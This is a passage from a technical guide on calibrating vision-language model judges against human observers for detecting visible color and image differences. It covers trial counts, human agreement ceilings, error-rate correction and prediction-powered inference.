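| 50 | 300 | 0.83–1.20 | 2.08–3.01 |
| 100 | 600 | 0.88–1.14 | 2.19–2.85 |
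| 400 | 2,400 | 0.94–1.07 | 2.34–2.67 |

Twenty trials per level are enough to show that a judge with a threshold of 2.5 is worse than people, but showing that a judge matches people takes many more. If the true thresholds are equal, each side needs at least 100 trials per level before the data can rule out a gap of more than 20%.

These figures describe a single observer, or a group whose members all have the same threshold. If individual thresholds typically vary by about 30%, the average of ten people is uncertain by about 20% either way, however many trials each person completes. Testing 40 people briefly would halve that uncertainty, so recruiting more people is usually better than giving each person more trials.

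The test also needs enough identical pairs. If a judge reports no differences in 60 identical pairs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs without an error.

### Deciding when the judge may decide

The shop can let the judge decide wherever its detection rate is within ten percentage points of the human rate, which in the example is only below a ΔE00 of about 0.4 and above about 4.6. Between these values, a person has to look. For flat colors, the judge adds almost nothing under this rule, since the shop needs ΔE00 to apply the rule and ΔE00 already identifies the easy cases.

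The rule is more useful for photographs, where no formula predicts visibility well. A rough measurement, such as the average color difference between the aligned images, can sort the pairs into small, medium and large changes. If the judge and people agree on large changes and disagree on medium ones, only the medium ones need a human viewer. The shop should choose the limits on one set of images and check them on another, because limits will look better than they are on the images used to choose them.

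The limits apply to one model version, one prompt and one image size. An updated model needs a new calibration because newer versions don't improve evenly. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B first noticed an increase in saturation at level 22.16, compared with 31.93 for its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B. But it first noticed a loss of brightness at 32.00, compared with 24.96 for the older model. Both models answered yes/no questions, so some of the change may be response bias, which would also affect a production judge.

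The shop doesn't have to repeat the human tests as long as the images and viewing conditions stay the same. It can save the image pairs and human answers, run the new model version on the same pairs and redraw the limits. Running a small set of pairs near the old limits every week can also reveal changes that a model provider hasn't announced.

A criterion such as "truer color" has no physical scale, but the images themselves can supply one. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that places item difficulty and rater ability on one scale, to compare 19 VLMs with 25 human raters on 30 audio descriptions (spoken accounts of a video for blind viewers). The best VLMs matched the experts' ratings about as well as human raters did, although their reasons were less reliable. The same method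 could show whether a judge fails only on image pairs that people also find difficult.

### The human ceiling

People's consistency limits how often a judge can agree with them. If two people each get 75% of forced choices right at the threshold, and their errors are independent, they give the same answer on only 62.5% of pairs. A judge with the same vision and independent errors would agree with either of them at that rate, so 62.5% agreement at the threshold matches a person's. A judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 75% of pairs, because it would add no errors of its own. At a ΔE00 of 2, the same calculation gives 94% agreement between two people.

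Ratings have two ceilings, which *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates for people's ratings of text. One is the correlation that a typical rater achieves with the other raters. The other is the correlation that an ideal judge would achieve by always giving the true average opinion, which falls short of 1 only because the average of a few raters contains noise. In the *ImagenWorld* comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.72 on overall quality, above the 0.68 of a typical person. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, the model was still well short of the ideal judge's ceiling in that study, which is roughly 0.9.

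Researchers often correlate a judge with the median of several people, but correlate people with one another individually. This gives the judge an unfair advantage because the median contains less noise than any one person's ratings. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by comparing each rater with the median of the others. They reanalyzed three studies of models that grade code summaries, code readability and commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program). With this correction, the best judge from each original study agreed with the panel less than a person did.

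Some judges still seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most, largely because of how those items are chosen. If items are picked because a panel disagreed on them, the panel's ratings are scattered by definition, so anyone outside the panel tends to look more sensible. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's role on code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Image pairs near the human threshold are disputed items of this kind, so a team that selects them because people disagreed should compare the judge with a fresh group of viewers.

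Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently match people's ratings more closely than the older judges did. Those ratings were of text and code, where taste matters more than perception, so the result is weak evidence about how well models judge visible differences.

### Correcting a rate with known error rates

Often the shop cares about a rate, such as the share of images with a visible flaw, more than about any single image. Suppose the judge flags 24% of images. Calibration has shown that it catches 80% of the images in which people see a flaw (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of those in which they don't (its specificity). The correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests is

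true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. As a check, if 200 of 1,000 images have a visible flaw, the judge flags 160 of those and 80 of the other 800, which makes 240 of the 1,000.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the two error rates. The interval can be wide. If the shop estimated sensitivity and specificity from 100 images each and ran the judge on 1,000 new ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. An interval ten percentage points wide takes about 400 human labels, even if the judge rates an unlimited number of images. That falls to about 325 if the calibration set has roughly two clean images for every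 flawed one, which is close to the split the paper's allocation rule recommends. The paper includes an example where 200 labels are enough, but the corrected rate there is zero, and the interval is unusually short because it can't extend below zero.

People might as well label the working images directly. If they label 200 random images and find flaws in 20%, the interval is about 14.5% to 25.5%, which is narrower than the corrected judge's interval. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge can beat people labeling the same number of images only if both exceed about 85%. This threshold rises to about 89% when the true rate is 20%. In their test on pairs of chatbot answers, none of seven judges was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

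### Why the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge is equally sensitive on the calibration set and the working images. This is often false for low-level properties, because sensitivity depends on the size of the differences. For example, the judge with a threshold of 2.5 detects 94% of differences at a ΔE00 of 5 but only 36% at 2.

Suppose the shop measures a sensitivity of 0.80 on images from export program A and uses it for program B, whose flaws are subtler. The judge catches only half of B's flaws. Program A has flaws in 20% of its images and B in 25%:

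| Program | True rate | Judge flags | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 14% |

The shop would conclude that B is better when it is worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, where judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. For the judge Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, where 0 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

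The correction also divides by that measure, so a poor judge magnifies every error in the calibration. Fiedler recommends reporting the measure for each system, with an interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. For the shop, that means labeling some images from both A and B.

### Combining a few human labels with many model verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the judge's error rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for problems such as counting and measuring in astronomy and ecology, where a machine-learning system can label everything but experts can label only a little. PPI takes the average of the system's labels as its estimate and uses the expert labels to determine how far to shift it.

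Suppose the shop has 10,000 images and the judge flags 24% of them. People label 200 images chosen at random and find a flaw in 21%, while the judge flags 25% of the same 200. The judge's rate is four points too high on this sample, so the estimate for the whole batch is 24 − 4, or 20%. This method doesn't assume anything about how the judge works, as long as the 200 images are a random sample of the batch.

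If the judge is poor, the shift is so uncertain that PPI does worse than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter, λ (not the lapse rate):

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other images − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ at 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 the result is ordinary PPI. The method chooses λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. In the example λ comes to about 0.6, and the estimate is 21 + 0.6 × (24 − 25), or 20.4%. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the methods give these margins of error:

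| Method | Data | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10,000 verdicts | ±0.8, around 24% instead of 20% |
| People alone | 200 labels | ±5.5 |
| Error-rate correction | Both | ±6.5 |
| PPI | Both | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | Both | ±4.2 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. If sensitivity were 0.60 and specificity 0.80, ordinary PPI would have a margin of about ±6.8, which is wider than with people alone.

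In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has a narrower margin of error than the error-rate correction in large samples. They also proved that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes/no labels under the same assumptions.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) showed that the share of human labels a judge saves with this method is about the square of its correlation with people. The shop's judge has a correlation of 0.66, so it saves about 43% of the labels, and 200 labels with the judge are as useful as about 350 without it. A correlation of 0.5 saves only 25%, and 0.9 saves 81%. Gao and colleagues tested their approach on six machine translation datasets, where it estimates the difference in quality between two systems. In that case, the relevant correlation is between the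 score differences people give the two systems and those the judge gives.

The choice between the methods depends on where the human labels come from. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI becomes biased when the proportion of flawed images differs between the calibration set and the working set, as it usually will if the calibration set is old. The error-rate correction still works in that case if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For low-level properties they may change, since a new batch can have smaller flaws. Labeling a fresh random sample of each batch and using PPI++ avoids both problems.

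### Methods that researchers have tested

Some methods try to improve the judge itself or its estimate of how likely it is to be right. A judge that estimates this accurately can refer its uncertain cases to people without anyone measuring the size of the change.

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, worked on the confidence of GPT-4o, which had to predict which of two generated images people preferred. An ensemble puts the same question in several wordings and averages the probabilities. The Bayesian version gives each wording a weight according to how well it predicts a few human choices, with a term that stops one wording from taking all the weight too easily. The researchers' own method, MMB, also groups similar images and learns separate weights for each group, so that one wording can count for more on landscapes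 and another on drawings. With ten wordings and 20 human choices, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Confidence on pairs meant to have no winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.839 |
| Best single wording | 81.2% | 0.127 | 0.831 |
| Plain average | 80.4% | 0.142 | 0.656 |
| Bayesian weights | 81.0% | 0.114 | 0.715 |
| MMB | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.705 |

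Most of the gain in accuracy came from not relying on a randomly chosen wording. The best single wording was within a point of MMB's accuracy, so the weights mainly improved confidence. The improvement held on about 14,400 image pairs not used to choose the weights, but those pairs came from the same dataset. Anyone judging a different kind of image would need to collect human choices for it, though 20 may be enough to start.

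The last column comes from a second dataset, in which the paired images shared a caption and the researchers assumed that neither should win. The ideal confidence is therefore 0.5, and every method exceeded it. Some of the excess may be justified, because two different images can differ in quality. Identical copies would be a cleaner test for a judge of visible differences. The study covers only overall preference, so it doesn't show that ensembles improve judgments of color or contrast. Its approach also requires access to the model's probabilities.

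Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, compared human and model JNDs directly, though the model was not a VLM. Observers picked which of two scatterplots had the stronger correlation. The model reduced each picture to about 1,000 texture statistics, such as how strongly edges run in each direction, and a simple classifier compared them. The classifier learned from the true correlations, without any human answers.

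Reda and colleagues gave 100 simulated observers new scatterplots and fitted Weibull curves to their choices. They refitted the human data from an earlier study in the same way, since that study had defined the JND differently. At all six correlation strengths, the model's JNDs were within or next to the 95% intervals of the human JNDs. At a correlation of 0.4, both JNDs were about 0.1. Like people, the model became more sensitive as the correlation grew stronger.

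The result held on new images, but the test was narrow because every plot had the same size, the same style and 100 dots. The simulated observers also varied less than the people did. Still, a model can reproduce average human thresholds without training on human judgments, and a small model built on vision research may be a better substitute for human observers than a large VLM.

Fine-tuning on human data is the most direct way to change a VLM's thresholds. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), researchers collected a million human judgments on 25,000 sets of three images and trained a VLM, TPIPS, to judge how similar two images are in whatever respect the prompt names. The training considerably narrowed the gap between VLMs and people. The researchers also gathered human judgments on the outputs of 17 image-processing and image-generating algorithms that were not in the training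 data. Unfamiliar algorithms are a much harder test than new pictures from familiar sources, and they resemble the change a judge faces when a shop switches its export software.

Training on the names of distortions needs no human viewers, because software creates the distortions. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) describes a VLM that learned to name the distortion in an image, such as blur, noise or a change in contrast. It named the distortion correctly in 91.45% of 3,576 test images, whereas an earlier model called nearly everything blur. Training the image encoder helped most. The test used the same kinds of artificial distortion as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind.

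This training also teaches a model to detect what software did to an image, whether or not people would notice. It could produce a judge that flags changes people can't see. If the shop fine-tunes its judge, it should treat the result as a new model version and measure its threshold again with pairs that weren't in the training data.
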